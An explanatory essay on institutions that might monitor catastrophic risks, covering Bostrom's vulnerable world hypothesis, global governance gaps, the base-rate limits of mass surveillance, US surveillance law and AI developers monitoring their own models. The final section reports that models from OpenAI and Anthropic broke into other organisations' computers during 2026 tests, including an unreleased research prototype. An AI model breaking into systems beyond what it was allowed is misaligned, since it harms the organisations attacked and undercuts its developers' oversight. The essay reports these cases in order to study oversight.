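# Which institutions could monitor for catastrophic risks and act on what they find

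## What a credible monitor has to do

Monitoring for catastrophic risk means detecting a potential disaster early enough for somebody to prevent it. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people, or destroys wealth, on a scale that ordinary institutions cannot absorb. Examples include nuclear war, a severe pandemic, the impact of a large asteroid, and the misuse or loss of control of a very capable AI system. After a train crash, investigators study the wreck, courts compensate the victims and engineers change the signals. Societies rely on this kind of correction for smaller dangers, but it does not work when the first accident does more damage than anyone can repair.

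Prevention then depends on pre-emptive information, which is evidence specific enough to justify intervening before a catastrophe happens. An order for the DNA of a deadly virus, from a customer whose laboratory turns out not to exist, probably qualifies, but the general knowledge that someone could build such a virus does not. A monitor is any person or organization, public or private, that collects this kind of information. Candidates include security services, AI companies, regulators, international inspectorates, insurers, auditors and private individuals.

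Someone has to collect the evidence, interpret it, decide what response it warrants, and act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes an episode from the American atomic bomb project that involved most of these steps. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, the project went ahead, and the Trinity test of 1945 confirmed the result. The written report, dated a year after the test, still called further work on the question "highly desirable".

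Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test of an early hydrogen bomb, weapons scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The error was one of interpretation. The scientists had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute to the yield, but the other contributed more. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

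### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Both stories are part of a larger argument that the world might need far better monitors than it has. Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

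He illustrates the point by imagining "easy nukes". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later established that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. No government could have removed glass, metal and batteries from the economy.

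Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. The world is in the semi-anarchic condition now, and he defines it by three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups on their territory from doing what nearly everyone condemns. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

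Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into types, and each would give a monitor something different to look at.

- Type 1 covers technologies that make mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. Easy nukes are the model. A pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year would also count, if one release could kill billions. The monitor would have to notice a handful of people among billions.
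- In Type 2a a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, for instance because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives. The evidence sits in military establishments.
- Type 2b is a severe version of global warming, in which a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary gain. Measurement is comparatively easy, and a monitor can tolerate missing a few offenders.
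- Type 0 is the hidden accident. Well-meaning and well-coordinated people use a technology because they think it worth the risk, and they have miscalculated.

Four remedies are possible in principle: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals well enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, or build institutions that can make states cooperate. Bostrom thinks the first two offer limited protection, so a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. For the worst Type 1 cases, this would include worldwide surveillance of individuals. In his view, the case for such powers is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not try to weigh the dangers of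 the remedy against its benefits.

The premise is open to doubt. Very few people want to bring about mass death, those who do may lack the skill or the connections, and existing means of doing terrible harm mostly go unused. Part of Bostrom's reply is that halving the number of people who would use a black-ball technology to destroy would reduce the risk by only a little, and he suggests 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose that there are N such people and that nobody knows how many of them it takes to ruin civilisation, with each power of ten up to N equally likely. Halving N then averts disaster only if the number required lies between N/2 and N, which is a share of log 2 / log N of the dangerous cases. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use the technology this way. One in a million would make N about 8,000 and the reduction in risk about 8 per cent, so the rarity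 of such people protects less than one would expect. But one in a million is a supposition, and nobody has counted. The groups he cites as real examples, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither came near to devastating civilisation.

The stronger part of the reply is that only Type 1 requires malice, while ordinary fear, greed or error is enough for the rest. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticizing Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good), points out that states have come closest to his threshold so far. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. The essay uses this to argue against a powerful world government, but it is also a reason to want monitors that can watch governments.

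The same essay makes the other main objection, that defences improve too. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems would protect people from a biological black ball without anyone watching laboratories. If every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, then a world that draws many balls at once is more likely to have the antidote when the danger appears, and a world that draws them quickly is exposed for less time. The argument is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Bostrom doubts that any protective technology against nuclear weapons is possible. Speed helps only if civilisation survives until the antidote arrives, and in his worst case a dangerous method is misused within hours or days of publication. Many defences also depend on a warning, because vaccine makers have to know which pathogen to work on and people have to know when to put on masks.

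*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arise, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. Someone near the friendly end can reject Bostrom's remedies and still want monitors, since the risks from asteroids and pandemics do not depend on which technologies people invent.

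### Five tests and how they conflict

It helps to judge any candidate monitor on its access to the facts, its competence to interpret them, its independence from those it watches, its power to act, and its answerability for its own conduct. Power in the full sense is power to stop, meaning the legal or contractual authority to halt an activity, which is rarer than authority to inspect, warn or publish. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself to someone who can correct or punish. A monitor with no independence at all is subject to capture, which means that it serves the interests of those it watches, or of those who appoint or pay it.

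Few institutions do well on all five, because strength on one tends to weaken another. A monitor's power to punish, for example, reduces its access to information. If a technician tears a glove while handling a dangerous virus, and the office that collects such reports can also close the laboratory, both she and her employer have a reason to say nothing.

The people most competent to assess a risk tend not to be independent of the work that creates it. The physicists best able to check Teller's worry about the atmosphere were the ones building the bomb, and Castle Bravo was a secret test, so outsiders could not check the calculations about lithium. In a more extreme example, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, where fire is practically unknown. Only someone who understood a good deal of chemistry would realise that a little oxygen and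 an intense spark could set the surface alight, and that person would also know how to do it.

Bodies that no single state controls tend to have little power over states. In 2010, for example, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an environmental treaty, adopted what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) notes that the decision is not binding, that the treaty has no means of enforcement, and that the United States, one of the most credible developers of the technology, has not joined the treaty.

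A monitor with the power to intervene is also harder to hold accountable when time is short. If it has to act within hours of a dangerous publication, it cannot first put its case to a court or a parliament. They can judge the decision only afterwards, perhaps without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a monitor with access to the most dangerous facts to account for itself. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the government bans nuclear physics but cannot tell the public why, because the explanation would reveal how to make a bomb. A similar problem arose in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy let a few designated experts put subjects off limits and helped the nuclear establishment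 carry on as before.

### Who sees the first sign

Access depends first on where the evidence appears. Astronomers will probably be the first to learn of an approaching asteroid, and they have no reason to hide it. National space agencies and research institutes do most of the searching, some of it funded by NASA, and share their findings through an international warning network. Objects wider than a kilometre could cool the whole planet, and those between 140 metres and a kilometre could do global harm indirectly.

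A government may well want to hide a nuclear test, but it cannot stop the explosion from shaking the ground. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network that includes seismic stations, so outsiders can detect an explosion without that government's consent.

A doctor, a vet or a local laboratory is usually the first to notice a disease outbreak, and reports then have to go through a national government before the World Health Organization (WHO) can do much with them. The WHO draws on more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, according to Rhodes and Kemp. An engineered pathogen is harder to detect before its release because there are no patients yet. The people who might notice something are colleagues, laboratory managers and the firms that supply equipment and synthetic DNA. That is why Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely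 monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. After a release, the outbreak looks at first like any other.

The first sign of a dangerous AI system will most likely appear inside the company that trains it, in test results or records of what the system did, because for a time nobody outside has the model. The company's staff have the best access and often the most competence, but unlike astronomers who track asteroids, they have commercial rivals. Bostrom remarks that a race could leave the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone who will take greater risks.

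### Why each beneficiary would rather someone else paid

Even where a capable observer exists, someone must pay for its work. A published warning is what economists call a public good, because one country's use of it leaves just as much for the others and nobody can withhold it from those who did not contribute. Suppose that a sky survey costs $100 million and that each of 190 countries would avoid $5 million of expected losses because of it. Together they would gain $950 million, far more than the survey costs, but no country would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each does best if the others pay. Nielsen argues that many aspects of safety are approximately public goods and that current markets undersupply them. He favours new financial instruments to correct this, and mentions taxes on technologies that harm third parties, including perhaps an "AI danger tax".

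Sometimes one beneficiary is big enough to pay for everyone. This is roughly the case with asteroids, where the United States pays for much of the work. Rhodes and Kemp warn that this arrangement needs a plan in case a major partner withdraws.

Those who supply the raw evidence may also see most of the benefit go to others. In 2006 and 2007 the international system for sharing influenza virus samples broke down. The WHO responded with a mechanism for tracing samples and a framework that includes stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for developing countries. Countries that share samples now have some assurance of getting something in return. Volcanology has a milder version of the problem. A global database of volcanic unrest lets researchers withhold new data for two years so that they can publish first, which is reasonable, but the delay is a problem for anyone who needs the data for a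 warning.

### What Rhodes and Kemp found

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, tried to map all the international arrangements that bear on catastrophic risks, which they define as risks that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population. They looked at treaties, UN agencies, expert networks, campaign groups and companies. They first published the survey in 2019, so its entries on disease and AI describe the world before the Covid-19 pandemic and before governments set up AI safety institutes, which test AI models for dangerous abilities but usually have no power to regulate.

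| Danger | Main arrangements in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Good detection, tracking and warning; work on deflection | Preparation for an impact; continuity of funding |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties; inspections of nuclear material; detection of tests | Planning for the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad disease surveillance; inspections for chemical weapons | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
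| Climate change | Extensive science and treaties | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding rules on research or use |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | Observatories and research networks | No responsible global body; no standard alert levels; some sites without adequate monitoring |
| Advanced AI | Expert groups and self-governance by companies | No direct international law |
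| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | No established global arrangement |

Overall, they found that no central body has the authority to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. Nor do the most likely risks always get the most coverage. The arrangements for volcanoes are much less extensive than those for asteroids, even though very large eruptions occur about once in 17,000 years, on the estimate they use, and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts only once in several hundred thousand years.

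A treaty also does not guarantee a monitor. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban carries out inspections, and had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year. The biological weapons ban had a support unit of three people and no inspections, after negotiations to create them failed in the early 2000s. For AI, Rhodes and Kemp could cite only a 2017 count of 45 projects aimed at high-level machine intelligence, of which 15 worked directly on safety research.

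The one clear success in the survey is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Use of those chemicals has fallen. The fuller text in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which reprinted the survey in 2024, credits the protocol's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with countries that haven't joined. The protocol backs measurement with penalties, which most of the other arrangements lack.

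In December 2025, the Global Challenges Foundation, which commissioned the 2019 survey, published a similarly pessimistic report on catastrophic risks by other researchers. It argues that global governance is increasingly inadequate to threats that cross borders, according to a summary by the Planetary Security Initiative (2026), *Global Challenges Foundation’s (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*.

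Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how much information about emerging risks intelligence agencies share with one another, or whether any of it could reach the international bodies that might use it.

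## Security services and the surveillance of individuals

Security services, meaning intelligence agencies and the police branches that work with them, are the best equipped to watch people who want to stay hidden. They can make companies hand over messages, search homes and recruit informants, and they or the police can usually make an arrest. Few other monitors combine so much access with the power to stop the people they watch. It is less clear how well their methods find people planning mass murder, since such people are very rare. It is also unclear what else the services will do with the same powers.

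### The High-tech Panopticon

The worldwide surveillance Bostrom envisions for the worst cases would take these methods about as far as they could go. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. People can take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

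The system Bostrom describes has some privacy protections. It blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers. A footnote describes a variant in which anonymised footage goes to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom gave the devices Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

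Bostrom says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. At that price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the system would cost today. He thinks it might save money even without preventing a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

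Bostrom is careful not to recommend such a system. It could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters unable to hide from an intolerant majority, and people who believed everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. The system would also do little about dangers from governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's control over its own population, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could well make such wars worse.

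Bostrom warns that waiting for a specific danger to appear before building the surveillance system could leave too little time, because construction would take years. In theory, a state could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

### How many innocent people a good detector flags

Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and surveillance software catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so roughly one flag in 8,000 will be correct.

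This is because a flag only multiplies the existing odds that a person is a plotter. This detector is 990 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person (99 divided by 0.1), which is far better than most real tests of human behaviour. But the odds that a random person is a plotter are one to 8 million, so the odds for a flagged person are still only about one to 8,000. The detector's flags are much more reliable in a group where offenders are more common.

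| Who is watched | Real offenders | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 1,000 | 990 | about 8 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 million listed suspects | 500 | 495 | about 1,000 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 high-risk facilities | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 1 in 2 |

All the numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. To measure the detection rate, engineers would need footage of many people preparing mass murder, and there have been too few cases.

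False flags do not by themselves defeat Bostrom's scheme, because an officer would first review each flag on a screen. If each review took ten minutes, 170,000 officers could work through 8 million flags in a day. Paying them would take a small part of a trillion-dollar budget, although the software would presumably make new mistakes every day. If the officers were as accurate as the software and made their mistakes independently of it, about one in nine of the people still under suspicion would be a plotter. A third independent, equally accurate check would leave 970 plotters and about eight innocent people.

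The weak point is the assumption that the checks make independent errors. The software and the officer may flag a student for the same reason, such as keeping yeast cultures, a centrifuge and papers on viruses in a garage, and then the second check adds little. The software also misses ten plotters out of 1,000, and the later checks wrongly clear another 20. That would be an excellent result in ordinary policing, but in Bostrom's worst cases one plotter could kill billions. To have a nine in ten chance of missing nobody, the whole process would need a 99.99 per cent chance of catching each plotter. Making the software more sensitive usually means flagging more innocent people too.

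The state's response to a flag matters a great deal. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the state acted on the software's judgement alone, achieving even that ratio would require a false-flag rate about 80 times lower than the one assumed here. He also mentions locking people up in advance whenever unreliable indicators put the probability of a city-destroying act above 1 per cent. One flag from this detector gives a probability of about 0.012 per cent.

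A milder option is available to the state, which could require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tags. It could instead bar people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment and otherwise leave them alone. The table shows how much a list helps, but its list contains only half the plotters, and someone has to decide who goes on such a list.

### Watching laboratories and suppliers

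Among the 1,000 facilities, an inspector who visits every flagged site will find the offender about half the time. A false alarm takes up an afternoon at a laboratory but may do a person much more harm. Facilities also keep records of staff, stocks and purchases, and regulators can make inspection a condition of a licence. The case for watching a few laboratories and suppliers is therefore much stronger than the case for watching everyone, and it depends less on an almost perfect detector.

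Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, checking the backgrounds of staff and making biotechnology suppliers verify who their customers are. Some of these controls already exist. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. In Bostrom's view, without global coordination, someone with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules. He also thinks the controls concentrate on samples of microorganisms, while the greater concern is increasingly information and technology.

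Targeted surveillance works only while the dangerous activity has to pass through places that someone can list. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, nobody could have listed everyone who owned glass and batteries. Bostrom therefore warns that targeted measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily. That is a reason to keep looking for new bottlenecks, but it does not show that universal surveillance would work where targeted surveillance fails, because software would also be less able to distinguish plotters from ordinary users if the materials were common household items.

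### What American agencies did with their powers

Domestic surveillance is unusually well documented in the United States, because Congress and an official oversight board have investigated secret programmes and published much of what they found. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church after press reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans. Its final report, in 1976, described abuses under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. Three telegraph companies had secretly given millions of private telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had tried to break up lawful political groups and to destroy Martin Luther King as a civil rights leader, partly by bugging his hotel rooms.

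The committee also cited an estimate by Congress's audit office that only 1.3 per cent of some 17,500 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. The work was supposed to produce pre-emptive information, but investigators obtained advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal, in about 2 per cent of cases. These investigations mostly concerned political dissent, so the figures are weak evidence of how the FBI would have done against a real plot to kill thousands of people.

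Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. From 2006 the court authorised the NSA to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Analysts started from a suspect's number and followed the connections outwards, at first for up to three steps. If everyone has 100 contacts, three steps can reach a million numbers. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about it.

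The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, examined the classified evidence on the bulk collection of telephone records and reported in January 2014. It identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

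This is about the best available test of population-wide collection, but it covered only call records, so it does not prove that richer data would be equally useless. The same Board reported in July 2014 that another programme, which collected the communications of selected foreigners, had been valuable against terrorism. This difference is what one would expect from the base-rate calculation.

### Section 702 and the missing watchdog

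The second programme rests on Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The court instead reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, and can approve them for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. That is roughly one in 23,000 people living outside the United States.

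Officials credit the programme with disrupting possible terrorist acts, revealing how criminals attack infrastructure with ransomware, and helping to locate the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri before a drone killed him in 2022. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, though this figure measures how much analysts use the material, not what they would have missed without it.

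Messages between a target and an American end up in the same database, and the FBI can search it for Americans without a warrant. FBI analysts have run improper searches related to the Capitol riot of January 2021, the racial justice protests of 2020 and political figures, according to the Associated Press's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The fall suggests that rules can restrain an agency that has the data. However, the figures are the FBI's own, and an opinion article, Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), says nobody can independently verify the programme's compliance record.

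Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. The extension failed partly because of concerns about privacy and partly because of concerns about who would control the surveillance system. Democrats refused to support an extension until President Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, his choice for acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known experience in national security, and the Associated Press reported that, as head of a housing agency, he had facilitated dubious mortgage-fraud investigations of people whom Trump saw as adversaries.

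Collection continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this one runs until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). After the approval expires, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November 2026 the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to restore it through the annual defence bill, or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

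The Oversight Board was in a weak position to inform that debate. Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and without the quorum it needs to act. Two of them sued, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, notes that Trump had fired them without cause. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that their lawyer told a federal appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had meant the Board to be independent. The lawyer argued that Congress had shown this by moving the Board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its founding law.

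The Supreme Court had made the former Board members' case harder in June, when it held in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the ruling as covering commissions that exercise executive power. The Board reviews and advises but cannot order an agency to stop anything, so its former members have some room to argue that the ruling does not cover them. If they lose, presidents will be able to dismiss Board members who criticise their agencies.

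### The turnkey totalitarianism objection

The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" describes the danger of building a complete system of control that a later ruler only needs to switch on. Max Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, credits it to Julian Sanchez, a privacy analyst. Sanchez made the underlying argument in a June 2013 post at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replying to colleagues who had defended the telephone records programme. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) called the post the most cogent analysis of the affair its writer had read.

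In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant, a rule they follow scrupulously for many years. He worries that the cameras would be very hard to remove, and that sooner or later they might fall to people who would use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. If the chance of this were 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 39 per cent over 50 years, so a good record under the present government gives only limited reassurance. The yearly risk of the catastrophe that the cameras are supposed to prevent would accumulate in the same way, so this calculation doesn't show which danger is greater.

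Borders goes further and argues that states are more dangerous than people like the lonely engineer in his opening example, who is making a deadly bacterium in his garage. He accepts that such people are a real danger, but says that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, and that nobody regulates the regulators. He adds that politics selects for arrogance and sociopathy, so even a wise leader will eventually hand the system to someone worse.

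Borders's main example is COVID-19, which he supposes began with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in research that the US government had helped to fund. He first assumes this for the sake of argument and later calls it very likely. The origin of the virus is disputed, so the example is weak evidence, but his argument requires only that official laboratories can be sources of danger too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. On the FBI's account, security services that watched garages but trusted government laboratories would have missed the source of the attack.

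The historical comparison is sound but limited to deaths under past technology, when an individual could not kill millions. Bostrom's argument is about inventions that would change this. The comparison does show that states have often had both the motive and the means for mass killing, and surveillance would increase the means. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that a centralised AI police force able to suppress any resistance could remove one of the restraints on rulers who might kill their own people. He expects that in many such scenarios rulers would also have less reason to do so.

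Borders prefers to reduce the number of people willing to use violence, through active moral practice and more people of ordinary decency checking up on one another. He admits that this would never eliminate the risk. It cannot replace monitoring, because even halving the number of would-be destroyers might help little.

Bostrom replies differently to Sanchez, suggesting that a cautious system built in calm times might pre-empt a cruder one that a frightened government would build after an attack. This is plausible, since the telephone records programme grew out of the emergency measures that followed the attacks of September 2001. But it depends on the cautious system keeping its safeguards in an emergency.

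### Courts and inspectors general

Legislatures, courts and inspectors general (officials who investigate their own departments) have all corrected American surveillance, though often late. Borders therefore overstates his case when he says that regulators answer to nobody.

The FISA court can refuse an application or order changes, but it normally hears only the government's side. It repeatedly approved the telephone records programme from 2006, but first set out its legal reasoning in a full opinion in 2013, after the programme was leaked. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the FBI's files, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the bureau's applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had not discovered these mistakes because they relied on what the FBI told them.

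Inspectors general depend on the executive as well. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

Ordinary courts can still limit surveillance. In Chatrie v. United States, the Supreme Court held in 2026 that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they collect "geofence" data, which shows whose phones were near a given place at a given time. Constitutional protection therefore applies even when police start with a crowd and look for a suspect within it. But most people monitored by a worldwide system would not have this protection. Even the proposed warrant rule for Section 702 would cover only searches for information about Americans.

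The expiry date in the FISA amendments is one of the stronger safeguards, because the programme ends unless a majority votes to continue it, and members of Congress could withhold their votes when they distrusted the people in charge. But the court's existing approval weakened this safeguard, and two senior senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. An expiry date would also be less effective for a system of cameras and tags that stayed in place after the law lapsed.

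### Structured transparency

Since a government can dismiss its overseers, some proposals try to build restraint into the monitoring system itself. "Structured transparency" means arranging information so that a decision-maker learns only what she legitimately needs to know. For example, when a laboratory orders a piece of DNA, suitable cryptography could let the supplier learn whether the sequence matches a list of dangerous ones without seeing the list or revealing the order to the list's keeper.

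Bostrom would add a rule that several independent stakeholders must give permission before the system operates. If there are five stakeholders and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, all five will be corrupt only once in 100,000 cases. If one president appoints all five and can dismiss them, the figure may be close to 10 per cent. So the cryptography cannot replace the independence of the people who hold the keys. The rule could also stop the system from operating in an emergency. If each stakeholder has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing, this will happen in almost a quarter of emergencies.

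The method works best for a narrow question, such as whether a sequence is on a list. It is much less useful for deciding whether somebody's behaviour is suspicious, because software would have to examine almost everything the person does. Whoever chooses the question could also misuse the system. If its operators can change the question, a system built to report only whether a person is assembling a bomb could report whether he attends opposition meetings. Bostrom suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He also warns of faulty designs and of imitations without democratic safeguards.

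One simple technical restraint, already in use, is not to hold the data at all. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in an ordinary criminal case. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, it provided only the dates when the account was created and last connected. A change of government could not have made Signal produce more from its existing records. The same restraint would also protect a plotter, so a monitor that has to find him would need another source of evidence.

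### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as people have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". The guarantee would rest on mathematical proofs where they apply and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, because he thinks it is impossible to prove a whole real-world system mathematically. He offers the idea as a counterpoint to "provably safe AI", which he thinks would protect people only if good actors built the most powerful systems.

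He bases his hope partly on evidence. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet he sees surprisingly little harm to individuals from Apple, Google, Microsoft or the NSA. He does not propose any of them as a model, but he wants to know why they have done less damage than he would have predicted in 2000.

These organisations may have behaved well partly because they operate in countries with courts, elections and a free press. If so, we can infer little from their behaviour about how a dictatorship would use the same data. Some harm may also be hidden, as it was when the CIA opened letters for two decades before the public found out.

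Nielsen's better argument is that surveillance systems could be designed to reduce abuse. Most have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and have often had no effective competition. He concludes that many ways to reduce abuse are untried, and cites Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge genuinely try to put users first. This is reasonable, but it is in tension with his remark that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is. If one organisation has to see everything to avoid missing anything, competitors cannot easily check it. This is less of a problem when monitoring a few hundred laboratories, since two rival inspectorates could visit the same building and compare results. Nielsen says that designing such a system would require extensive further work.

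## AI developers watching their own systems

Unlike a security service, which has to look for suspects among strangers, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) owns the system it has to watch. It can record nearly everything the system does and switch it off without asking a court. In 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of the break-ins came close to a catastrophe, but they are the best available evidence of how quickly developers notice problems in their own systems and how soon they tell anyone.

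### What only the developer can see

Developers never release some of their models. A prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used for research was responsible for most of the worst break-in of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Developers also switch off some of the usual safeguards to test what models can do without them. The riskiest behaviour may therefore occur where no customer or regulator is present.

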